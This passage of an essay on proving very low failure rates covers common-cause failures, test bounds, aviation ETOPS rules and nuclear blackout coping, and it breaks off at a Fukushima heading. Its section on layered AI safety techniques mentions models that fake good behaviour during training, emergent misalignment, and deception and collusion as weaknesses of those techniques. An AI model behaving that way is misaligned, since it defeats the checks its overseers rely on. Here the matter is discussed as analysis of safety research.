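Cost used to be the other main objection to the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. This removes much of the expense but does not show that the versions fail independently. Since 27 people at two universities made the same mistakes, there is little reason to expect 27 programs from one language model to avoid sharing mistakes.

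### Layers of AI safety techniques

Developers of AI systems use a similar strategy called defence in depth. No single technique reliably keeps a system from causing harm, so they combine several and hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much protection this provides. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent. It rises to 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, so nine of the techniques add no protection. In that case, a single technique that failed one time in a hundred would make harm ten times less likely than all ten together.

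They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques have almost the same weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where another AI system supplies the ratings according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

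Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps, or if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. All three also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. None of them prevents emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. These shared weaknesses are unsurprising, because all three adjust a pretrained model through feedback on its outputs.

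Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be well behaved. Representation engineering identifies and changes patterns of activity inside the model. It might fail on a model that is pretending, but it does not depend on human judgement of the answers. Dung and Mai think that combining the two could prevent almost all the failures they consider, but that both remain vulnerable when good behaviour does not carry over from training.

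The analysis is explicitly exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, the summary table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but both may occur according to the discussion. A more basic limitation is that the table records whether a technique could fail under a given condition, but not how likely that condition is. The table can therefore be used to look for common causes, but not to estimate β.

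By the valve formula, if 5 per cent of each layer's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten (β = 0.05), the probability of harm would be about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. That is fifty million times the figure for independent layers, and adding ten more layers with the same weakness would not change it. Adding one layer that failed half the time, but independently of the others, would cut it to 0.0025. This supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that research should often favour a less reliable technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

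## Whether a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

A calculated failure rate depends on estimates of common causes and design faults, which are the estimates designers are least sure of. Engineers can avoid relying on them by running the finished system for a long time and counting its failures. This works well for a limit such as 10⁻³ per demand. For 10⁻⁹ per hour it would take hundreds of thousands of years, so engineers have long argued about whether other evidence can substitute for the missing operating time.

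### The 3/T bound

Suppose a system with a constant failure rate λ runs for T hours without failing. The probability of such a run is exp(−λT), which is 5 per cent when λT is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so 3/T is called the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate.

For that limit to be 10⁻⁹ per hour, T must be 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A hundred units running in parallel would need 3,400 years. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same arithmetic works for demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 demands without failure as the evidence needed for a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, which is often feasible on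 a test rig.

A system that only just meets the limit would probably fail the test. At a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has a 5 per cent chance of running for 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure. It would need a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, nearly thirty times lower than the limit, to have a 90 per cent chance.

Aircraft in service accumulate hours much faster than a laboratory does, but still too slowly to demonstrate the permitted failure rate. The fleet of 5,000 airliners in the first section flies 300 million hours before the last one retires. If a particular failure condition never occurs in that time, the upper limit on its rate is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the permitted value.

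The bound also has conditions. The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, someone or something must notice every failure, and nobody may change the system during the test. (It applies equally to tests of an AI model, which a later section covers.)

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine and reject the obvious ways around this bound. They first defend the premise that software can have a failure rate, which some engineers dispute because a program does not wear out. They argue that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, a program that handles K inputs an hour fails at a rate of about Kp. Flight control software handles around ten inputs a second. For a failure probability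 of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the aviation limit, p can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The simplest method is to treat the program as a black box and wait for it to fail. If the program meets the requirement, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. One failure is also not enough to estimate a rate. The tester should expect to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies, to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, with a small chance of error in either direction.

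Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing by using the history of debugging. Each time the program fails, a programmer removes the fault, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six successive bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation therefore reduces the testing somewhat, but not nearly enough to make it practical.

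The remaining possibility is to combine several separately written versions and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in a million, that the system fails when two of them do, and that it receives one input per second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Because the system fails whenever two versions fail together, a system with a failure rate around 10⁻⁹ per hour needs each pair of versions to fail together at least as rarely. Measuring how often they do takes as long as testing the whole system as a black box.

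A long test without joint failures does not show that program versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low. More elaborate models of joint failure have the same difficulty, because someone has to check that they hold at very low rates. Experiments on programs that fail fairly often can refute a model, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it for programs that almost never fail.

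Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level they can test or give up on measuring compliance. I think no one has found a gap in this argument as it applies to continuously running software and to statistical evidence alone. The argument does not show that such software is unsafe, or settle how much weight other kinds of evidence deserve.

### What past operation implies for the next t hours

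Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Someone with no relevant knowledge might treat all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the updated distribution has the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over it gives

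probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀ this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next ten hours is 99 per cent, and the next million hours 0.1 per cent. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, a system must already have run for a billion hours without failure. The same distribution gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the Bayesian and classical results agree here.

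Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since developers usually know something about their product. They therefore asked how confident an assessor would have to be before a 1,000-hour test to conclude from it that the system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the assessor must already give it a 46 per cent chance, so the test adds only 4 percentage points.

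A developer's record is unlikely to justify such a strong prior. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about it before, the probability of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. In practice, nobody can even confirm that the ten earlier systems had failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹.

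Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor cannot just count the hours that the program ran before the repair as evidence about the repaired program.

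The aviation software guidance of the time dealt with this problem by prescribing good development practice instead of setting a numerical requirement for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a requirement derived from a risk analysis has to cover design faults too. They preferred to design the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low software failure rate. They cited British nuclear guidance, which did not allow an assessor to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

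In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail on no more than 10⁻⁹ of demands, a hundredth of the figure for the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier. They also complained that the industry had collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work, for example on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

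They said that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, for example, is very different from air traffic control.

### Combining prior evidence with operating experience

The Sizewell B nuclear plant is an example of how regulators can deal with limited confidence in a failure rate. Its protection system had a software-based primary part and a simpler hardware backup. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software was originally required to fail on no more than 10⁻⁴ of demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the backup. The regulators accepted this figure based on the development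 process and analysis of the code, and extensive testing later supported it.

Some of the assessors seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert says only that the probability of failure on demand is below y, with a remaining doubt of x. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this statement is that the system fails on exactly a fraction y of demands with probability 1 − x, and on every demand with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

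x + y − xy

An expert who is 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ gets a bound of about 10⁻², ten times higher than the 10⁻³ that the informal reasoning would have allowed. To get a bound of 10⁻³, the expert would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the same 10⁻⁵ rate.

The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, which a short period of operation can rule out. After n demands without failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on roughly one demand in n, because a less reliable system would probably have failed already. The bound becomes approximately y + x/(en), where e is about 2.718. For the same expert, 4,602 demands without failure reduce the bound from 10⁻² to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

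For continuous operation, prior confidence in a low failure rate can greatly reduce the hours of testing needed. If an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, about 3.7 million hours without failure bring the worst-case expected rate down to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A large fleet can fly that many hours in a year or two. However, the reduction depends entirely on the 99 per cent confidence, which the assessor still has to justify with evidence about design and development. Passengers on the first flights also have only the weaker bound that applies before those hours have been flown.

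### The probability that software has no faults

Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice and mathematical proof support the claim that a program has no relevant faults better than the claim that it fails at a particular low rate. A program without such faults will never fail because of its design. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a program has no such faults, the chance of any software failure in the fleet's whole life is at most 1 per cent. A condition that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a 26 per cent chance of occurring in that time, so by this measure being 74 per cent sure that the program has no such faults is as good as meeting that rate.

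This makes the goal look much more attainable, but even 74 per cent is hard to justify for a large program. A proof can contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. The remaining probability is also more serious than the comparison suggests, because a fault with a common triggering condition may cause many aircraft to fail before anyone repairs it.

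The approach is most promising for a small backup channel next to a complicated main one. A backup without faults cannot fail on the same inputs as the main channel, so an assessor can bound the system's probability of failure by multiplying the main channel's failure probability by the probability that the backup has a fault. If these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the system's probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁵, provided that the reasons for doubting one channel are not also reasons for doubting the other.

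### When testing is practical

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers give up on measurement too readily. It describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program A and a mechanical part B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly give A an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. If the evidence for A supports only 10⁻², A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, more often than C, and improving C would be a waste of effort. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of ten can prevent this mistake.

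Such an estimate is often practical. A claim of 10⁻⁶ per demand at 99 per cent confidence requires about 4.6 million tests without a failure, and Ashmore's automated set-up ran 320 a second on each processor core. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, input combinations, which 32 cores could test in less than four hours. An exhaustive test leaves no statistical uncertainty, although the requirements, the test hardware or the checking program could still be wrong.

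Ashmore concedes that real-time software is different, because supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would take 4.6 million hours of testing. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls from over a million years to sixteen months. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Testing can support strong claims about a shutdown function that acts on a few simple inputs, but not about a flight control program whose behaviour depends on a long history of inputs.

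### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Where testing is impractical, an assessor has to rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

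P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then 10⁻⁶, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure would barely change the overall probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which in this formula would be negligible next to the chance of a flaw.

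It is reasonable to assume that at least one in a thousand arguments for a very low failure rate is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every serious error leads to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on correct doses. A flaw can be in the underlying theory, the model of the particular system or the calculation. The FAA's faulty formula for hidden failures is an example from aviation.

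Although a flawed argument could have overestimated the danger, Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is close to zero, the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. A second, independent argument helps, even though it too might be flawed. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the total probability in the example falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹. As with separately written programs, it is difficult to find two arguments that do not share their mistakes.

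The weakest input is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is largely guesswork. If that probability were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total would be only twice the report's figure. The formula therefore does not give a corrected failure rate, but it shows that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is uninformative by itself and supports the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

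### Automated driving

Road traffic is a useful test of these limits because human drivers crash often enough to give a measurable standard. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/T rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

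The usual conclusion, that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale, was right, but at least one company has since accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September 2026 it published a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences in that comparison.

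| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The mileage is clearly sufficient for all three outcomes. With three serious crashes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, which is 13 per cent of the human figure. Smaller samples are less informative. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but at the human rate its 8.6 million miles there would have produced only about two, with a 15 per cent chance of none.

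Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, and it publishes no separate comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had three deaths over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 5 per cent chance of recording none. Although the death rate has not been measured, there is good indirect evidence to expect fewer deaths. Serious crashes show a large drop, and in a Waymo simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it.

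The figures come from Waymo, although it uses crash reports that the regulator requires, publishes the data and follows methods from peer-reviewed papers. It does not correct for some differences between human crash records and its own. Because many human crashes are never reported to police, this probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. The results cover surface streets in cities with little snow, so they are not evidence about motorways or icy roads. They also combine many software versions, so if the newest version has a new fault, most of the 271 million miles were driven without it.

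### Evidence about long or widespread events

Past operation gives the least evidence about rare events that affect many units or last a long time. For widespread events, this is because the whole fleet counts as one unit of exposure. Suppose a company operates 3,000 driverless cars for a year without a particular type of failure. If that failure affects one car at a time, the company has 3,000 car-years of evidence, and the upper limit is one failure per thousand car-years. If it would stop all the cars at once, as a faulty update or a lost data connection might, the company has one fleet-year of evidence, and the upper limit is three failures a year. Doubling the fleet would double the size of these events without adding evidence about how often they occur.

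Duration has a similar effect on the bound for expected harm. If an event that does harm h has not occurred in T years, its expected harm could still be as high as 3h/T per year, at 95 per cent confidence. If an electricity company has thirty years of records and has never had a certain type of one-hour blackout, that type contributes at most six minutes of expected blackout a year. If it has never had a thirty-day blackout, the limit is three days a year. To lower that limit to six minutes, the company would need 21,600 years of records without a thirty-day blackout.

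A system can therefore have a good average and still have a serious weakness. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. One day without service equals 480 years of permitted downtime, and meeting the requirement for a few decades gives very little evidence of whether such a day will occur.

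## Events that last a long time

A failure rate per hour measures how often emergencies begin, but a backup has to keep working until the emergency is over. An engine with a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours has a one in 100,000 chance of stopping in the next hour and a one in 10,000 chance of stopping in the next ten. Whether its hourly rate is good enough therefore depends on how long the crew will need it. Aviation regulators had to address this when airlines wanted to cross oceans in twin-engine aircraft, as did nuclear regulators when they decided how long a reactor should be able to withstand a loss of electricity.

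### Two engines, far from an airport

US rules keep a twin-engine airliner within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at its speed on one engine, unless the FAA authorises more. Flights beyond that distance are called ETOPS, now short for extended operations. According to the FAA (2007), the agency first made exceptions in 1977, allowing 75 minutes over the Caribbean. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985, so that twin-engine airliners could fly from the United States to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. Worldwide, airlines made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

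Let r be the rate at which one engine shuts down, per hour, and D the diversion time, meaning the hours it takes to reach an airport after a shutdown. With two engines running, one of them stops at a rate of 2r per flight hour. The chance that the other then stops before landing is about rD. If the shutdowns are independent,

rate of losing both engines ≈ 2r²D per flight hour

This is the same formula as for two units with an alarm and a repair time, except that the danger ends with a landing instead of a repair. With r at 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one shutdown in 50,000 hours, the result is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a one-hour diversion and 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ for three hours. Since r is squared and D is not, halving the shutdown rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the risk would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a twelve-hour diversion.

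Some of the formula's simplifications exaggerate the danger. It treats the aircraft as if it were always at the point farthest from an airport, although an aircraft spends much of an ocean crossing closer to one. It also assumes that nobody restarts an engine, and that an aircraft is lost if all its engines fail. In 2001, though, an Air Transat A330 that had lost power in both engines because of a fuel leak glided to a runway in the Azores.

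Other simplifications make the flight look safer than it is. The formula leaves out the extra strain on the remaining engine, and a headwind can make a diversion take longer than the planners' still-air estimate. The formula also treats the shutdown rate as constant and rD as small, which is reasonable here. By far the most important assumption is that the two engines fail independently.

### The shutdown rates regulators require

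The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness rules, limits the shutdown rate for each combination of aircraft and engine across its world fleet. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the simple formula to those limits.

| Approved diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines per flight hour, by 2r²D |
|---|---|---|
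| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ at two hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ at three hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ at five hours, 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ at ten |

The limit for 120 minutes is stricter than it looks, because a manufacturer whose engines exceed a rate of 0.02 also has to list corrective actions that would bring them down to that rate. At 0.02, the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for two hours. All the other values in the table are also close to the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic conditions, and within the factor of three that the FAA tolerates.

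These shutdown rates are high enough to measure, unlike a rate of 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours, in which an engine at the strictest limit would shut down two or three times. So few shutdowns give only a rough estimate. Two in 250,000 hours is a rate of 0.008 per 1,000 hours, which is within the limit of 0.01, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the estimate is 0.025. The risk of losing both engines depends on the square of the rate, so it could be six times what it would be at 0.01.

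After approving an airline, the FAA monitors its average rate of engine shutdowns over twelve months. Small airlines disliked this because a single shutdown can keep their rate high for a year. For example, ten twin-engine planes that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown puts the airline at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. The FAA has said that it first looks for a common cause behind the shutdowns, and that it will not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate.

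### The European risk model

*AMC 20-6*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has its own risk model. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, the model starts from the accident record, as the British did for Concorde. Jet aircraft had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes. EASA allots 1 per cent of that rate to the complete loss of thrust from independent causes, which gives a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the simple formula, the shutdown rate for a three-hour diversion can then be no more than 0.022 per 1,000 hours, and the American limit of 0.02 is just below that.

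Beyond 180 minutes the limit tightens to 10⁻⁹. EASA explains that the older target assumed worse engines than manufacturers now build. It calculates the risk with a longer formula:

p = 2 × C(T − t) × Mt ÷ T

Here T is the length of the flight and t the diversion time, both in hours. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, and M is the rate at the higher power that the remaining engine needs. From ten years of manufacturers' data, EASA takes C as half the overall rate r and M as twice r. The two adjustments cancel, which leaves

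p = 2r²t × (T − t) ÷ T

The extra factor, (T − t)/T, appears because an aircraft that loses an engine in the last t hours has less time left to its destination than a full diversion would take. EASA's example is a 20-hour flight that loses an engine halfway, ten hours from a landing. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, p is exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, half of what the simple formula gives. Because p is an average over the 20 hours, the chance of losing both engines on that flight is 20 times p, or 2 × 10⁻⁸.

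European and American regulators disagreed about how to use such a model. The Europeans wanted the permitted shutdown rate to fall gradually as diversions get longer, from 0.014 per 1,000 hours for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. (EASA's formula gives both values for a 20-hour flight.) The FAA preferred a flat 0.01 for all diversions over three hours. It argued that engines this reliable no longer need to limit how far an aircraft may fly from an airport, and that the limit should instead depend on the system that runs out soonest. The FAA's rule is stricter for diversions just over three hours, and it avoids a new engine assessment each time a manufacturer asks for a longer diversion time.

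### When both engines fail for the same reason

EASA acknowledges that accidents involving engines come mainly from causes its formula leaves out, such as engines that burst, crew errors after a shutdown, and single causes that affect several engines. Extra engines did not prevent two events of the last kind. An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three of its engines because mechanics had installed the same small part wrongly on each, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747.

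Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, made this objection when an industry working group proposed longer diversions. It argued that if only one shutdown in a thousand had a shared cause, the loss of both engines would be 1,668 times as likely. That factor is much too high. At a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a twin loses one engine about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If one in a thousand of these shutdowns has a cause that also stops the other engine, shared causes stop both engines 4 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ for independent failures on a three-hour diversion. The combined rate is about 18 times the independent rate.

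Still, a factor of 18 puts the aircraft more than forty times over the limit of 10⁻⁹. Even with engines at the stricter rate of 0.01, shared shutdowns would stay below that limit only if fewer than one shutdown in 20,000 involved both engines, a fraction too small to establish from service data.

This is a sound objection to the claim that losing both engines is extremely improbable, but a weaker objection to long diversions. If both engines stop at once in mid-ocean, the aircraft can glide for perhaps 100 miles, so it can't reach an airport whether the nearest is one hour away or three. The length of the diversion matters mainly when the engines stop one after the other, for example because the remaining engine is worn and fails under the extra load. Airlines therefore monitor engine condition on ETOPS aircraft. They also have special procedures for maintenance on both engines, which guard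 against shared causes of failure at any distance from land.

### Supplies that run out

The system that runs out soonest is often the fire protection in the cargo hold. It releases a gas that suppresses a fire for as long as the concentration stays high enough. The hardware may work perfectly, but once the gas has gone the protection is certain to fail. For a system with a fixed capacity,

frequency of unprotected events = frequency of events × probability that an event outlasts the supply

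Better valves and a second detector do not change the last factor. More gas does, and so does a nearer airport.

The FAA sets a duration instead of calculating this probability for each route. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an airline planning a diversion of up to 180 minutes may rely only on airports that the aircraft can reach on one engine at least 15 minutes before its shortest-lasting system runs out. A three-hour diversion therefore needs 195 minutes of fire suppression. The extra 15 minutes allow for a wait or a second attempt at landing.

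For longer diversions, the airline has to include the forecast wind and temperature, but it may calculate the time for fire suppression at normal speed on all engines. This assumes that a cargo fire and an engine failure will almost never coincide. The FAA puts the historical rate of hold fires at about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is about 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour for a twin with engines at the stricter limit and a five-hour diversion. But an engine that bursts can start a fire by throwing hot metal into the hold. Defense Daily reports that the working group recognised this case but noted that the damaged lining might not retain the suppression gas, however much the aircraft carried.

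A duration requirement also protects only against the fires it was written for. Fires elsewhere in the fuselage have destroyed aircraft within tens of minutes, and even the old 60-minute rule allows aircraft to fly too far from an airport to land in that time.

Fuel can also run out, and the extra engines on four-engine aircraft made this risk easy to overlook. After a loss of cabin pressure, the crew has to descend to about 10,000 feet, where the engines burn more fuel per mile. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft with ordinary fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight and found that if it lost pressure between roughly 7.25 and 12.5 hours after departure, it could not reach its destination or return to its starting point.

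A decompression would leave the aircraft without enough fuel to reach an airport if it happened during that window, which is a third of the flight. The FAA estimates that decompressions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, so on a route without other airports the aircraft would run out of fuel at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. This is at least thirty times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Earlier rules required enough oxygen for such an emergency but not enough fuel. Since 2007, three- and four-engine passenger aircraft that fly more than 90 minutes from an airport have had to carry enough fuel to reach one.

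### Generators that start and generators that keep running

A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, about 7 per cent of its full power at first and roughly half a per cent after a day. Most plants need electricity to pump this heat away. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators have to start and then run until the grid comes back.

Analysts separate a generator's probability of failing to start on demand, q, from its hourly rate of failure while running, λ. Over an outage of D hours, the chance that one generator fails is about q + λD. With q at 3 × 10⁻³ and λ at 10⁻³ per hour, values of the same order as US experience, the two terms are equal after three hours. In a longer outage, most of the risk comes from generators that start normally and stop later.

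To obtain one number, the analyst has to choose a value for D, the mission time. US risk assessments usually take 24 hours, on the grounds that most grid failures end sooner and that help arrives within a day. The choice has a large effect on the result. Take two generators that both start, fail independently at 10⁻³ per hour, and receive no repairs:

P(both fail within D hours) = (1 − exp(−λD))²

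The probability that both generators fail is 0.06 per cent for a 24-hour outage and 4.6 per cent for a 240-hour outage, so an outage ten times as long is about eighty times as likely to include a failure of both. The risk grows faster with duration than it does for the aircraft, because a diversion begins when one engine has already stopped and only one more has to fail. At the start of a grid failure both generators work, and both have to fail before it ends, which makes the risk roughly proportional to the square of the duration D.

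Common causes and repairs both slow this growth. Common causes do so because the probability of a shared failure grows only in proportion to D. If 5 per cent of each generator's failures also disable the other, the probabilities become about 0.17 per cent and 5.3 per cent. If there are no common causes but mechanics can repair a failed generator within a day, the probability for 240 hours falls to about 1 per cent.

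The average length of outages can be a poor guide to the risk from long ones. Suppose that 99 of every 100 grid failures last one day and the other lasts ten days. If the two generators fail independently and are not repaired, the ten-day outage accounts for about 45 per cent of the risk of losing both, although it raises the average length by only 9 per cent. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida had no grid connection for more than five days and depended on its diesel generators.

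Tests provide little evidence about a run this long. American plants typically run each generator for about an hour every month and for 24 hours every year or two. They usually store about seven days of fuel for each generator, so the calculation for 240 hours depends on a fuel delivery.

### Withstanding a blackout

A station blackout is the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators. The plant then has to rely on batteries and on pumps that run on the reactor's steam. A 1988 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time, called the coping duration, and recover from it.

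The NRC's guidance on the rule has coping durations between 2 and 16 hours, and most plants ended up with four or eight. The time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often it is likely to lose the grid and how soon the grid should return. Generators have to meet a target reliability of 95 or 97.5 per cent per demand. The NRC's staff chose these combinations to keep core damage from blackouts down to around 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the rule states a duration but derives it from a frequency. In simplified form the derivation is

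frequency of core damage = frequency of grid loss × P(generators fail) × P(power returns too late)

If a plant loses the grid once in 25 years, its generators fail in 0.2 per cent of those cases, and one of the resulting blackouts in ten outlasts the coping duration, multiplying the three gives a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year for blackouts that outlast it. A longer coping duration lowers the fraction of blackouts that exceed it. But the multiplication is valid only if each probability allows for whatever caused the grid failure. A storm that brings down the power lines may also flood the generators and block the roads that repair crews need.

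### Fukushima Daiichi

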